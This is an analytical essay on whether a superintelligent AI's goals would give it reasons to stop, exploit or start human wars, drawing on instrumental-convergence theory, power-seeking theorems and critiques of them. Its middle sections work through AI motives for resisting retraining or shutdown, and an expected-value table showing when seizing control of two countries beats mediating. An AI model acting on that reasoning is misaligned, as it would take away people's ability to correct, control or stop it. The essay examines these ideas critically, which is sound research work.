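# Superintelligent AI, human conflict and the use of AI for war

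## What the question means and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) could affect war in two ways. An AI far more capable than people might have its own reasons to stop, ignore, exploit or start human conflicts. People might also use AI for war regardless of its reasons, because governments want military advantage and companies can earn money by supplying it. Philosophers and computer scientists have mostly studied the AI's reasons, at first by argument and lately by experiment. Judging what people would do requires looking at budgets, laws and the record of past wars. Whether an AI would have reasons to involve itself in human conflict and whether people would use it for war are separate questions that can have different answers, although films about murderous military computers combine them.

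Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, imagined a superintelligent machine whose only aim is to calculate more digits of pi. Suppose a university owns such a machine, no army has any claim on it, and nobody has ever asked it about strategy. Then two neighbouring states drift towards war, and the power stations that supply its computers are likely targets. If war breaks out, the machine will calculate fewer digits, so the war is relevant to its aim even though nobody gave it a military task.

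An example of the reverse case is a program that picks out vehicles in drone footage for an artillery unit. It has no understanding of the war, no plans and no preference about who wins, but people have still used AI like this in war. They could use much more intelligent machines in the same way. Turchin and Denkenberger conclude in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI* that the owners of an AI perfectly matched to their own goals would probably still arm it and try to dominate the world. This is a judgement about how the owners would behave, based on historical analogies and a guess about what sort of person would want such an AI first.

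So a reassuring answer to one question does not settle the other. If researchers proved that AIs never acquire unwanted goals, militaries would still have the same uses for them. A treaty that kept AI out of every army would not change the pi machine's stake in the power stations.

### The terms

Superintelligence means an AI far more capable than the best people at nearly all intellectual work, including strategy and persuasion. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as quoted in Wikipedia's article of the same name, describes a system that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades, but they don't qualify because they excel in only one domain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) also distinguishes superintelligence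 from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match the most competent people at most intellectual tasks. It suggests that a superintelligence might stand as far above people as people stand above frogs. Intelligence has a rather narrow meaning in this literature. Bostrom uses the word for skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which leaves out wisdom and kindness.

An agent is anything that chooses actions based on their expected results, whether a person, a company or an AI. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with a final goal. Bostrom's example of an instrumental goal is filing a tax return, which almost everyone does only because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of nearly everything else they want. Peace can be a final goal, as it is for a pacifist,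 or an instrumental one, as it is for a shipping insurer that loses money when ships are sunk. An AI might favour peace for either reason, and an observer might not be able to tell which until peace no longer helped the AI achieve its other goals.

Saying that a machine has a goal describes its choices, not its feelings. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the computer scientist Omohundro (2009) called a system intelligent if it tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it, whatever its inner workings. That definition suited a time when people expected to write the goal into the program. Developers now train models on large amounts of data, so researchers have to infer a model's final goals, if it has any, from its behaviour.

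An AI is misaligned if its goals differ from those its developers or users intended. A misaligned AI need not be malicious or malfunctioning. The pi machine is misaligned if its builders wanted a general research assistant, but aligned if they wanted only digits of pi. Alignment does not guarantee peace, because an AI aligned with an aggressor shares the aggressor's aims.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle go with nearly any final goal. There are some exceptions, such as a mind that badly wants to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis implies that nobody can count on a sufficiently intelligent machine to see for itself that war is senseless or wrong. Someone who believes in objective moral facts may object that a superb reasoner would discover those facts and be motivated by them. Bostrom replies that a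 machine could be skilled at planning without having whatever faculty grasps moral facts. He uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday, and who may well be irrational but can still plan flawlessly.

The thesis is about what is possible and doesn't estimate how likely it is. Under the thesis, designers could build a superintelligence that valued human welfare, though Bostrom suspected that one that valued only calculating the digits of pi would be easier to build. He wrote that in 2012, before developers began training large models on human writing. Models trained that way learn a great deal about human values, so his suspicion may be less secure now. But a model can still know what people value without having it as a final goal.

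Human conflict means organised violence between groups of people, or the serious threat of it, and war is its large-scale form. Turchin and Denkenberger define war more broadly. Following the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, they define it by its effect on an opponent's will and existence, regardless of the weapons used or the number of deaths. On their account, an AI that quietly disabled a country's nuclear missiles would have committed an act of war in that country's eyes. Their definition covers cases that a definition based on deaths would miss, but it also counts almost any successful use of power by an AI as war, which assumes much that needs an argument. The narrower definition avoids this problem and also distinguishes wars between people from a struggle between people and an AI.

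Writers on AI sometimes describe human conflict, or humanity itself, as an obstacle to a machine's goals. Something is an obstacle only in relation to a particular goal. A mountain is an obstacle to an engineer who wants a straight railway, but not to a painter who wants a view, and the engineer can tunnel through it without feeling any hostility toward it. Similarly, the war near the power stations is an obstacle to the pi machine because bombs could hit the stations. If the machine's computers were on another continent with their own power supply, the same war might be irrelevant. It would help the machine if it distracted officials who were about to shut the machine down.

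None of these cases requires the machine to be hostile or friendly to people. Bostrom thinks that the pi machine would, in many situations, have reason to remove potential threats, and he notes that people might be among them. It would turn on people if it expected to produce more digits that way than by cooperating, and would otherwise cooperate. Similarly, if a machine ended a war to protect its electricity, that would not be evidence that it cared about the soldiers.

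### Where the question comes from

The idea that people would build strategic machines for war and then lose control of them is older than the theory of machine goals. Turchin and Denkenberger translate a passage from Stanisław Lem's 1959 novel *The Investigation* in which a character describes how the nuclear arms race would end. Once the weapons have reached their limit, only the brain of the command staff is left to improve, so each side builds an electronic one. A machine that can see ten moves ahead always beats one that sees eight or nine. A parliament that stops to debate funding for the machine's next enlargement lets the enemy get ahead, so parliaments lose their say.

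Omohundro argued that a machine with no military purpose, such as a chess machine, could also do harm. He was speaking in Memphis in March 2008, at a conference where Ron Arkin had just discussed the ethics of military robots and suggested that some listeners might be wishing for chess machines instead. Omohundro said that unless its designers took great care, a chess machine would resist anyone who tried to switch it off, copy itself onto other computers and steal resources. His comparison of it to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess" is vivid, but it implies hostility, which his argument does not require.

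In *The Basic AI Drives*, the paper behind the talk, Omohundro (2008) called such tendencies "drives" and predicted that they would appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design unless someone explicitly counteracted them. Omohundro (2016) later reported, in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble explaining the logic to friends, while members of his lecture audiences had stood up, red-faced, and shouted against it.

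Bostrom's 2012 paper kept Omohundro's idea but narrowed the claim. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge that willpower might resist. People file tax returns, for example, without having an urge to do so. Omohundro had written about systems of any design, but Bostrom proposed what he called the instrumental convergence thesis, that many intelligent agents with very different final goals would probably share some instrumental goals, such as survival and resources. His 2014 book took the argument to a much wider public. The 2012 paper left a gap that matters a great deal for war. Bostrom conceded that a superintelligence that might have to deal with others of its kind would face strategic considerations that nobody yet fully understood, and that these might seriously qualify his examples.

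Turchin and Denkenberger argued in 2018 that preparing for war is itself an instrumental goal that very different AIs would share. In their view, earlier writers had neglected this possibility because they pictured the first superintelligence as so far ahead of its rivals that it would hardly need to fight. Turchin and Denkenberger also wanted to connect research on autonomous weapons with research on superintelligence, which had developed as separate fields. The two are still only weakly connected. Rendall and colleagues observe that international relations scholars who write about AI and war have dealt overwhelmingly with narrow systems, built for particular tasks. Their own paper treats war between states and the loss of human control over AI as distinct dangers, either of which could result from a race for superintelligence.

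### AI at the end of 2026

No superintelligence exists yet, but AI systems have advanced very fast. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude model, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about the distribution of prime numbers that had stood since 1859. The formal version runs to about 17 million lines, and mathematicians certified it by computer within a day, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published the same month, lists two open problems in black-hole physics among those its newest models solved in testing. One engineer gave Fable 5.2 an empty folder and asked it to design an operating system. The model coordinated more than a thousand subordinate agents for eight days and produced one that boots on a laptop,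 according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a review by an entrepreneurship professor, calls the model "almost" AGI, meaning nearly as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. With less than an hour of the professor's time, it wrote a research paper that would have taken people months. But the paper ran to 182 pages because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything, and the model skipped the public registration of methods that the professor had asked for. Most of these achievements are in mathematics, science and software. They are weaker evidence about strategy and persuasion, which would matter most in a war, and the professor's standard for AGI expressly left out dealing with other people.

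Militaries already use AI. Turchin and Denkenberger noted in 2018 that armies had accepted it in drones, and they expected its use to spread to logistics, targeting and strategic planning. Rendall and colleagues now describe a trend towards automating warfare, and frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, sell to defence ministries. People have therefore directed AI to war before the existence of any superintelligence that could have its own reasons for war.

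## How an AI's goals could make human conflict matter to it

A nearby war mattered to the pi machine because the machine needed electricity. An AI with almost any long-term goal would similarly depend on things that wars destroy.

### From a final goal to a stake in war

Suppose a museum gives an AI the final goal of cataloguing every species of beetle, which will take decades. The AI would need computers, electricity, money, and people or robots to collect specimens. Bostrom argues that nearly every final goal creates a need for resources, because an agent with good enough technology can use matter and energy for almost any purpose.

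The AI also has an instrumental reason to survive, even if it places no value on survival itself, because it can keep cataloguing beetles only while it is running. Bostrom points out that software can copy itself and switch computers, so it may not need to protect any particular machine. It matters more that some future system still has the goal. If someone retrained the AI to catalogue moths, it would catalogue fewer beetles, so it has a reason to prevent the retraining.

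A project that lasts decades also requires the AI to forecast when equipment will arrive, what it will cost and which countries will let collectors in. Bostrom's list of convergent instrumental goals includes information but not predictable surroundings. Much the same reasoning applies to both, since an agent makes better decisions when it knows more about what will happen.

War threatens all of this. Armies use up fuel and metal, governments take over factories, and bombs cut power lines and wreck data centres. A government might order the museum to hand over its AI and then retrain it to plan supply convoys, which would end the beetle project. Borders close and prices jump, making ten-year forecasts unreliable. Bostrom's paper does not discuss wars between people, so this is an inference from his argument that adds only ordinary facts about war.

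AISafety.info's beginner introduction, *Different goals may bring AI into conflict with us*, takes the same reasoning much further with Peelie, an imaginary robot that values only peeled oranges. Peelie has reasons to buy oranges and knives and to persuade people never to switch it off. It also has a reason to seize control of its building, and then of the country, in case people there try to stop it from seizing the building. AISafety.info uses the story as an illustration and doesn't consider it realistic. A war that closed the port where the oranges arrive would matter to Peelie long before it had any reason to seize a country. The early steps are much easier to defend than the last ones, and most of the dispute about instrumental convergence is about how far a real AI would go.

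A war could also help an AI, for instance by increasing demand for its services, so an AI with a stake in a war may not want peace.

### What decides the size of the stake

How much a war matters to an AI depends partly on how far into the future its goal extends. In *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that has to fetch coffee within five minutes. Taking over the world doesn't help this AI if it can't do so in that time. A war next year is irrelevant to it for the same reason. The beetle project is much more exposed to war. If each year brings a 0.5% chance of a ruinous war, the chance of at least one is about 2.5% over five years but 39% over a century.

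An AI's stake in human conflict also depends on how large an area its goal covers. An AI that manages a single greenhouse may have no stake in a war on another continent, but Bostrom warns that narrow goals can lead to wide interests. An AI that valued only what happened on its home planet could still use resources from elsewhere to build computers and defences for that planet. Even an AI with the goal of making 32 paperclips might keep gathering resources to recheck that it had made 32. This example assumes that the AI doesn't have to give up or risk anything that matters to it to get the extra resources. Each check is worth less than the one before, so an AI that had to risk something substantial for the next one would stop.

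Another factor is how much the AI depends on human industry. Today's AI systems run on chips, electricity and repairs that people provide, and a war between industrial states could interrupt all of them. An AI that had its own factories and power supply, with backups in distant places, would lose less in such a war. Dependence gives an AI a reason to protect human industry, but that reason weakens as machines replace the people who do the work. The AI would then also lose less by harming people.

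The AI's strength relative to people affects both how much a human war matters to it and what it can do about one. An AI much weaker than the armies around it might be able to do little except store backups abroad. A more capable one could help the two governments reach an agreement, and one far stronger than humanity could dictate terms. Yet an AI that strong could also defend its own power supply, so a human war would threaten it less. Rivals matter too, since Bostrom notes that an agent competing with others of similar power may find that gathering more resources isn't worth it.

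### Ignoring, mediating and seizing control

To illustrate the trade-offs with invented numbers, suppose the beetle project is worth 100 to the AI if nothing interferes. There is a 10% chance of a war, which would destroy part of the project and leave it worth 60. The AI can ignore the danger, mediate between the two sides, or seize control of both countries so that neither can fight. Mediating halves the chance of war but leaves the AI 0.5 worse off. Seizing control removes the risk of war, but if the attempt fails, people shut the AI down and it loses everything.

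To compare the options, multiply the worth of each outcome by its probability and add the results.

| Option | Calculation | Expected worth |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the danger | 0.90 × 100 + 0.10 × 60 | 96 |
| Mediate | 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 60 − 0.5 | 97.5 |
| Seize control, 10% chance of failure | 0.90 × 100 + 0.10 × 0 | 90 |
| Seize control, 1% chance of failure | 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 0 | 99 |

Seizing control beats mediation only if the chance of failure is below 2.5%. At a 10% chance of failure it is the worst option, even though it is the only one that removes the danger of war. The threshold depends on how good the alternatives are. If mediation were impossible, seizing control would beat ignoring the danger at any chance of failure below 4%. If mediation were certain to prevent the war and nothing else about it changed, it would be worth 99.5, and the threshold would fall to 0.5%. People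 could therefore make a takeover less attractive by getting better at settling their own disputes.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, proves a general result of this kind. An agent can accept its present position or risk a bad outcome for a chance at a more powerful position. If the more powerful position would make it better able to bring about every sort of outcome, an agent that maximises expected value and prefers some outcomes to others will take the risk, provided it is small enough. How small the risk must be depends on the agent's goals.

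The example treats seizing control purely as protection against war, but an AI in control of two countries could also use their resources. If that doubled the project's worth to 200, seizing control would be worth 100 even at a 50% chance of failure, more than mediation would be worth. The example also assumes that the AI knows its chances. An AI that believed it had a 1% chance of failure when the true figure was 5% would choose an option worth 95 over one worth 97.5. The example also leaves out the possibilities that other AIs might interfere and that waiting might be better than acting now.

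The most important omission is any value the AI places on people. Suppose the AI subtracts points for the harm an attempted takeover would do to people. With a 1% chance of failure, subtracting more than 1.5 points makes mediation the better choice again, so an AI with only slight concern for people would leave them in charge. But if seizing control would double the project's worth, the AI would have to subtract more than 100.5 points. The amount of concern needed to prevent a takeover therefore depends on how much the AI could gain from one.

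### When an agent trades and when it takes

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents a mathematical model of an agent that can draw resources from the part of the universe where people live. The model divides the universe into regions, each with a state. The agent assigns resources to the regions, and those resources determine what it can do in each one. Its actions change a region's state and may use up or produce resources. Each region's final state has a utility, a number that measures how good the state is by the agent's goals. The agent picks the strategy with the highest total utility.

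The agent is indifferent to a region if the region's state doesn't affect the agent's utility. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that the agent often would not leave such a region alone. They define a "cheap lunch" as a plan that replaces the resources it uses and also produces new ones, as solar panels can generate more energy than was used to make them. If the agent can carry out such a plan in the region with resources that it isn't using elsewhere, at least one of its best strategies takes resources from the region. If those resources would let it do better elsewhere than it otherwise could, all of its best strategies take resources from the region.

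They extend this result to an agent that places some value on the region. Let *u* be the most utility the agent can get elsewhere without the region's resources, *u*′ the most it can get elsewhere with them, and Δ the largest difference the region's state can make to its utility. If *u*′ > *u* + Δ, every optimal strategy still draws resources from the region. In the beetle example, the AI's concern for people likewise mattered only if it was large compared with what the AI could gain.

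An AI could get resources from a region by trading with the people who live there instead of robbing them. Some earlier writers expected intelligent machines to behave ethically because cooperation and trade are useful for almost any goal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that an agent in their model trades only as long as trade brings in more than force or other means would. They think it is reasonable to expect trade as long as the machine is not much more powerful than all of humanity. A machine with a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals, might gain far more by rearranging the Earth in ways that people couldn't prevent than by trading.

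Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that an agent can take resources from both space and the Earth, so plentiful resources in space wouldn't be enough to make powerful machines ignore humanity, as other writers had suggested. It would also matter whether collecting the Earth's resources yields more than it uses up. They cite estimates of about 10 million joules of sunlight a day for each square metre of land, plus about 100 million joules of chemical energy stored in plants and other living matter. These figures make the Earth worth harvesting if people can't resist, but they don't show that it would be worth fighting a war over.

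A toy version of the model also shows how people can lose out even when an AI values the region where they live. An agent gains energy by scrambling bits and spends it on setting other bits to 1. If it is indifferent to a region and has enough work to do elsewhere, it scrambles almost every bit there. If it values the region, it sets many of the bits to 1 and scrambles nearly all the rest. Inhabitants who preferred some other arrangement don't get it in either case. An AI that valued peace above everything else might similarly impose a kind of peace that few people wanted.

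The model leaves out important features of war. It contains no chance events, so it can't represent a 10% risk of war or a takeover that might fail. The agent knows exactly what its actions will do. Other agents can appear only if the agent can already predict how they will respond, and the model has no natural way to represent the agent's own destruction. The model therefore shows that an agent would take things by force if that served its goals better, but it doesn't address whether force would do so against people who plan and fight back.

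### What the theorem about power proves

Destruction is the most direct danger a war poses to an AI. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) studied agents that can be shut down or destroyed in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They used Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical description of an agent's choices. In each of a finite set of states, the agent chooses an action that leads to another state, and chance may affect which one. A reward function assigns a number to each state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible.

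They define the power of a state as how well an optimal agent could do from there on average, across many possible reward functions:

POWER(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\* is the total reward that an optimal agent collects when it starts in state *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for *s*, which the formula subtracts because the agent cannot change its starting state. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to later rewards, and E is the average over reward functions. Suppose rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of one random number. An agent that can choose the better of two states and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers.

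The theorem depends on swapping rewards. Any reward function under which shutdown is the best place for the agent to end up can be changed by swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for another state where the agent could settle. The agent then does better by staying on. Each reward function that favours shutdown therefore has a counterpart that favours avoiding it, so at least half of the ways of rearranging the same rewards favour avoiding shutdown. The majority grows with more alternatives. If the agent can settle in three states with different rewards, and shutdown is one of them, shutdown has the highest reward in only a third of the arrangements.

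Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. A player who dies immediately reaches one "game over" screen, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of other final situations. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli raised the minimum proportion from half to three-quarters for one small environment. They suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make immediate death the best choice in Pac-Man.

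Turner and colleagues' results apply to agents that choose perfectly in finite environments. The result about shutdown also assumes that the agent cares about its average reward over the very long run. From these results, the researchers conjecture but do not prove that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They say they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking agents would disempower others. So the theorem supports the claim that many agents would have a reason to avoid being bombed, but it doesn't show whether they would do so by moving to a safer data centre, stopping the war or disarming both sides.

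### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks these arguments fall well short of showing that AIs would take over. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often conflate. "Goal Realization" is the claim that some things, such as power, would make an agent more likely to achieve a wide range of goals. "Goal Pursuit" is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things. "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit" adds that they would do so to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. The case for expecting a catastrophe requires the third claim, but most of the arguments support only the first.

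Thorstad compares power to money, which would help him achieve many of his goals. But he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An AI might likewise find power useful and still refuse to disempower humanity to get it.

Slight misalignment would not remove this restraint. An AI that placed a little too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it would be very unlikely to conquer the world to make them drink more. Thorstad argues that the misalignment would have to be severe. The AI would have to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or value something else so much that the achievable gains outweigh that harm. In the beetle example, the first case is a loss of less than 1.5 points, and the second is a takeover that multiplies the project's worth.

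Thorstad grants that training can go wrong. Researchers trained one agent to open chests with keys, and it learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. But he expects such errors to become rarer and smaller as developers train more capable systems on a wider range of situations. To illustrate this, he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he describes as far from the best, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence about the model's final goals because, as Thorstad himself observes, a system that wanted to disempower humanity would be unlikely to announce its plans.

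His criticism of Turner and colleagues' theorem is stronger. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states where the agent does something harmless, like counting sheep, and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same mathematics implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Developers could then make AIs safe by offering them Dreamland, which seems too easy. The natural reply is that a sensible agent would treat all those states as much the same, but then counting states doesn't reveal much about whether the agent would avoid shutdown either. The result depends partly on how finely the modeller divides up the possibilities.

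Thorstad also questions what rearranged rewards have to do with real agents. Suppose someone would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping those preferences on paper doesn't show that the person could easily have grown up with the opposite values. Developers likewise don't choose an AI's goals at random, so the share of possible goals that favour a takeover isn't the probability that a trained AI has such a goal.

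### The replies and what survives

Bostrom's much older paper partly answers Thorstad's bank analogy. Thorstad leaves the bank alone because he has other final goals, whereas the only final goal of Bostrom's machine is to calculate pi. The analogy therefore works only if the AI has something like scruples. Thorstad can reply that Bostrom showed such a machine to be possible but gave little reason to expect developers to build one. Both points seem right to me, and they shift the question from whether power is useful to what goals training produces.

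Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) makes the six-premise argument that Thorstad criticises. It holds that agents much more intelligent than people would plausibly have instrumental incentives to seek power over them if the agents' objectives were problematic. In the later essay with the coffee example, Carlsmith adds the conditions that the AI's goals reach far enough into the future and that its incentives as a whole favour a takeover. This partly answers Thorstad's objection by accepting that the usefulness of power is not enough on its own. A commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* added that a violent takeover may not be worthwhile if it has even a small downside. As takeover becomes easier, its advantage over a compromise can also shrink.

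Tarsney replies to an earlier version of Thorstad's criticism, and to the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, with a more general mathematical argument. Gallow had argued that agents with random desires would have only a bias towards certain choices, and that disempowering people might even reduce an AI's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with. Tarsney defines an agent's power as the range of outcomes, and of probabilities for those outcomes, that it can bring about. If one position offers everything that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it.

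Real choices are rarely that simple, because most options open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict what agents with unknown goals would tend to choose. An agent that finds most outcomes nearly ideal mainly wants protection against the few terrible ones, so it might give a high priority to preventing a devastating war. An agent that finds most outcomes nearly worthless wants a better chance of the few it likes, and might accept some risk of war to get it.

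Near-absolute power would be useful for nearly every goal, because an agent that had it could bring about almost any outcome. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts more about an AI with a good chance of gaining such power than about one with many rivals. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's account of trade also suggests this. Tarsney adds that a 50% chance of the first superintelligence seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. This makes Thorstad's objection less reassuring, since people can have good reason to guard against a disaster that nobody has shown to be likely.

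But Tarsney does not claim that real AIs will have random goals, and does not settle when seeking power means taking it from others. For example, if everyone in a group would accept any member's choice of pizza toppings, each member has complete power over the toppings without taking power from anyone else. People compete for power when they want different things and will not give way, as in a war.

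*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that people's ability to override an AI is a disadvantage to the AI whatever its goal. To avoid the problem of random goals, it derives this from premises about persistence instead of assumptions about which goals are common. That answers one of Gallow's criticisms but leaves Thorstad's main question open, because even if every AI had some reason to dislike human control, other things it valued could matter more. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in replies to critics, still hold that instrumental convergence suggests AIs will seek power and self-preservation. They add a separate argument that AIs will form goals that conflict with human ones, which is the sort of further premise that Thorstad thinks the case needs.

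The claim that human wars could matter to an AI holds up fairly well against Thorstad's objection, because it assumes much less than Catastrophic Goal Pursuit does. Thorstad writes that he hopes to be paid every month. A war that closed his university would threaten his salary, and he could want to prevent it without wanting to rule the world. An AI could have equally modest reasons to move its backups or offer to mediate.

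The case for seizing control is much more conditional. It applies to an AI that has a far-reaching goal, places little value on people compared with what it could gain, and has a very good chance of success. None of the theorems shows how likely that combination is. With the numbers above, an AI that mediated only for the sake of its beetles would have reason to seize control once its chance of failure fell below 2.5%, even if it had kept the peace for a long time.

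## Why an AI might want to stop human wars, and how

An AI that kept the peace to protect what it depends on would be protecting chip factories, data centres, power stations, cables and the people who repair them. The 2026 US-Israeli war with Iran damaged some of this infrastructure, which gives us evidence about how it fails.

### What AI runs on and how war breaks it

Chips are the hardest part to replace. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes more than 90% of the most advanced chips used in AI, according to DW's *Taiwan's AI surge fuels global power, amid growing risks* (2026). American companies design many of these chips but rely on Taiwan to build them. Vera Rubin, a new AI platform from the chip designer Nvidia, has 150 Taiwanese partners in its supply chain, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*.

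TSMC also makes AI chips in Arizona, but far fewer. A consultant quoted by the New York Times estimates that the Arizona plant processes about 30,000 wafers (the discs from which chips are cut) a month, compared with 250,000 to 300,000 advanced wafers in Taiwan. A Taiwanese report of that story, 聯合新聞網's *川普親赴台積電動土典禮！紐時揭為何美企仍難擺脫對台灣依賴*, adds that every chip made in Arizona is still flown to Taiwan for packaging, the step that prepares it for use in a computer. New packaging plants in the United States should partly solve this within a few years. Until then, a war or blockade that closed Taiwan's factories would also keep Arizona's chips from being packaged. Existing AI would keep running at first on chips already in data centres, but AI companies would struggle to expand or replace worn-out parts.

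Data centres are easier to hit. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers* (2026) describes this as the first time a country had deliberately targeted commercial data centres in wartime. Chan's *Iran's revenge* (2026) reports that the strikes damaged buildings and disrupted the power supply, and that water used to fight the fires caused further damage.

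Amazon groups its data centres into regions, each with at least three separate zones, so that other sites can take over when one fails. But the zones in a region are all within 100 kilometres of each other, which leaves them exposed to the same war. In April a second Bahrain zone failed and the whole region went offline, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). On 15 September Amazon acknowledged that it couldn't recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones. Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the damage in Bahrain exceeded what its services "are designed to withstand". Most customers had moved their data in time.

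It is unclear whether AI attracted these attacks. Iran hit the Bahrain site again on 21 July and said it did so because Amazon provides cloud services for US military intelligence, as Goldman reported in *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026). The Georgia Tech article expresses more doubt. American rules normally keep military data in the United States or on military bases, and data centres were a small share of the civilian sites that Iran hit. They are also large, fragile and without air defences of their own, so Iran may have hit them because they were easy targets. On 11 March, a missile that was apparently American or Israeli also struck a data centre belonging to a state-run bank in Tehran.

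A data centre also needs a connection to its users. Undersea cables carry about 95% of international data traffic, and those in the Gulf follow only a few routes through the Red Sea and the Strait of Hormuz, according to *Iran War Threatens Strait of Hormuz Subsea Internet Cables*, a briefing by the law firm Steptoe. *Iranul amenință centrele de date din Golf*, a Romanian report by Știrile ProTV on a CNN analysis, cites a consultant who says that a data centre with full power but no reliable connection could become an isolated collection of hardware. But another analyst in the report says that the global network has no single point of failure. The analysts expected sustained attacks to seriously harm Gulf economies without crippling the American one.

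Repairs are slow even for one of the world's richest companies. Six months after the first strikes, Amazon was still replacing equipment in the UAE, and its next promised update on Bahrain was not due until early 2027. Technicians need safe access and deliveries of spare parts. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that the closure of the Strait of Hormuz has delayed some new data centres.

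People have mostly responded by planning to spread their computers out, and an AI could do the same. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that the UAE is revising its plans for a 5-gigawatt AI data centre project because of the war, and may build a network of sites across the country instead of a single campus. Construction has generally continued on more than $100 billion of AI projects in the Gulf, despite a sharp rise in insurance costs. But laws can make moving harder. The think tank Asia Society points out that Gulf states require sensitive public data to stay within their borders, which limited where Amazon's customers could move.

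An AI could copy its weights, the numbers that training produces, to another continent much faster than it could end a war, so an AI with backups abroad would have a fairly weak reason to stop a war that threatened a few data centres. It would have a much stronger reason to stop a war that threatened its supply of chips, because it couldn't copy a Taiwanese chip factory the way it could copy its weights.

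### Helping governments find a settlement

The least intrusive way to stop a war is to help the two sides agree. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100 to each, and each would lose 10 by fighting a war over it. If both think they have a 50% chance of winning, each expects 40 from fighting, so both prefer any split that gives each more than 40. Political scientists call these splits the bargaining range. But suppose one state thinks it has a 70% chance of winning and the other thinks it has a 60% chance. They then expect 60 and 50 from fighting, which adds up to 110, so no split of the territory satisfies both.

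An AI could help by correcting governments' estimates of their odds in a war. Governments find this hard to do themselves because each gains from bluffing and would help its enemy by revealing its weaknesses. An AI that both sides trusted could examine their secrets and tell them only the odds. Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI could reduce the misperceptions that lead to conflict and help monitor arms control agreements. They also warn that AGI could make deception easier, and that a government might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems.

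Mediation would suit an AI that was weaker than the armies around it, or one that wanted people to settle their own disputes. Both governments would have to trust the AI not to leak their secrets or lie to them. If the AI had a stake in the outcome, such as a power station in the disputed territory, it would find that trust hard to earn.

*AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on AI mediation, which Google DeepMind ran with people in Britain. Small groups gave their opinions on divisive public questions. A language model drafted statements meant to win the whole group's support, the participants criticised them, and the model revised them. The research involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators about 56% of the time, and their views often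 moved closer together. This is encouraging but weak evidence about war, because the participants had no armies or military secrets, and agreeing to a statement didn't oblige them to give anything up.

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a survey of large-scale risks from AI, proposes experiments in which an AI helps people communicate and reach agreements. In one game, Bob controls a video game but doesn't know its goal, while Alice knows the goal but has no controls. Alice loses points if she writes her own message to Bob, but not if she sends one that an AI suggests. The AI does well if it gives Bob useful information while saving Alice effort. In a harder version, both players have their own goals, and the AI can propose a contract that takes effect if both accept it. Critch and Russell think any given attempt to resolve global conflicts with AI is unlikely to succeed, but that the possible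 benefits make it worth trying.

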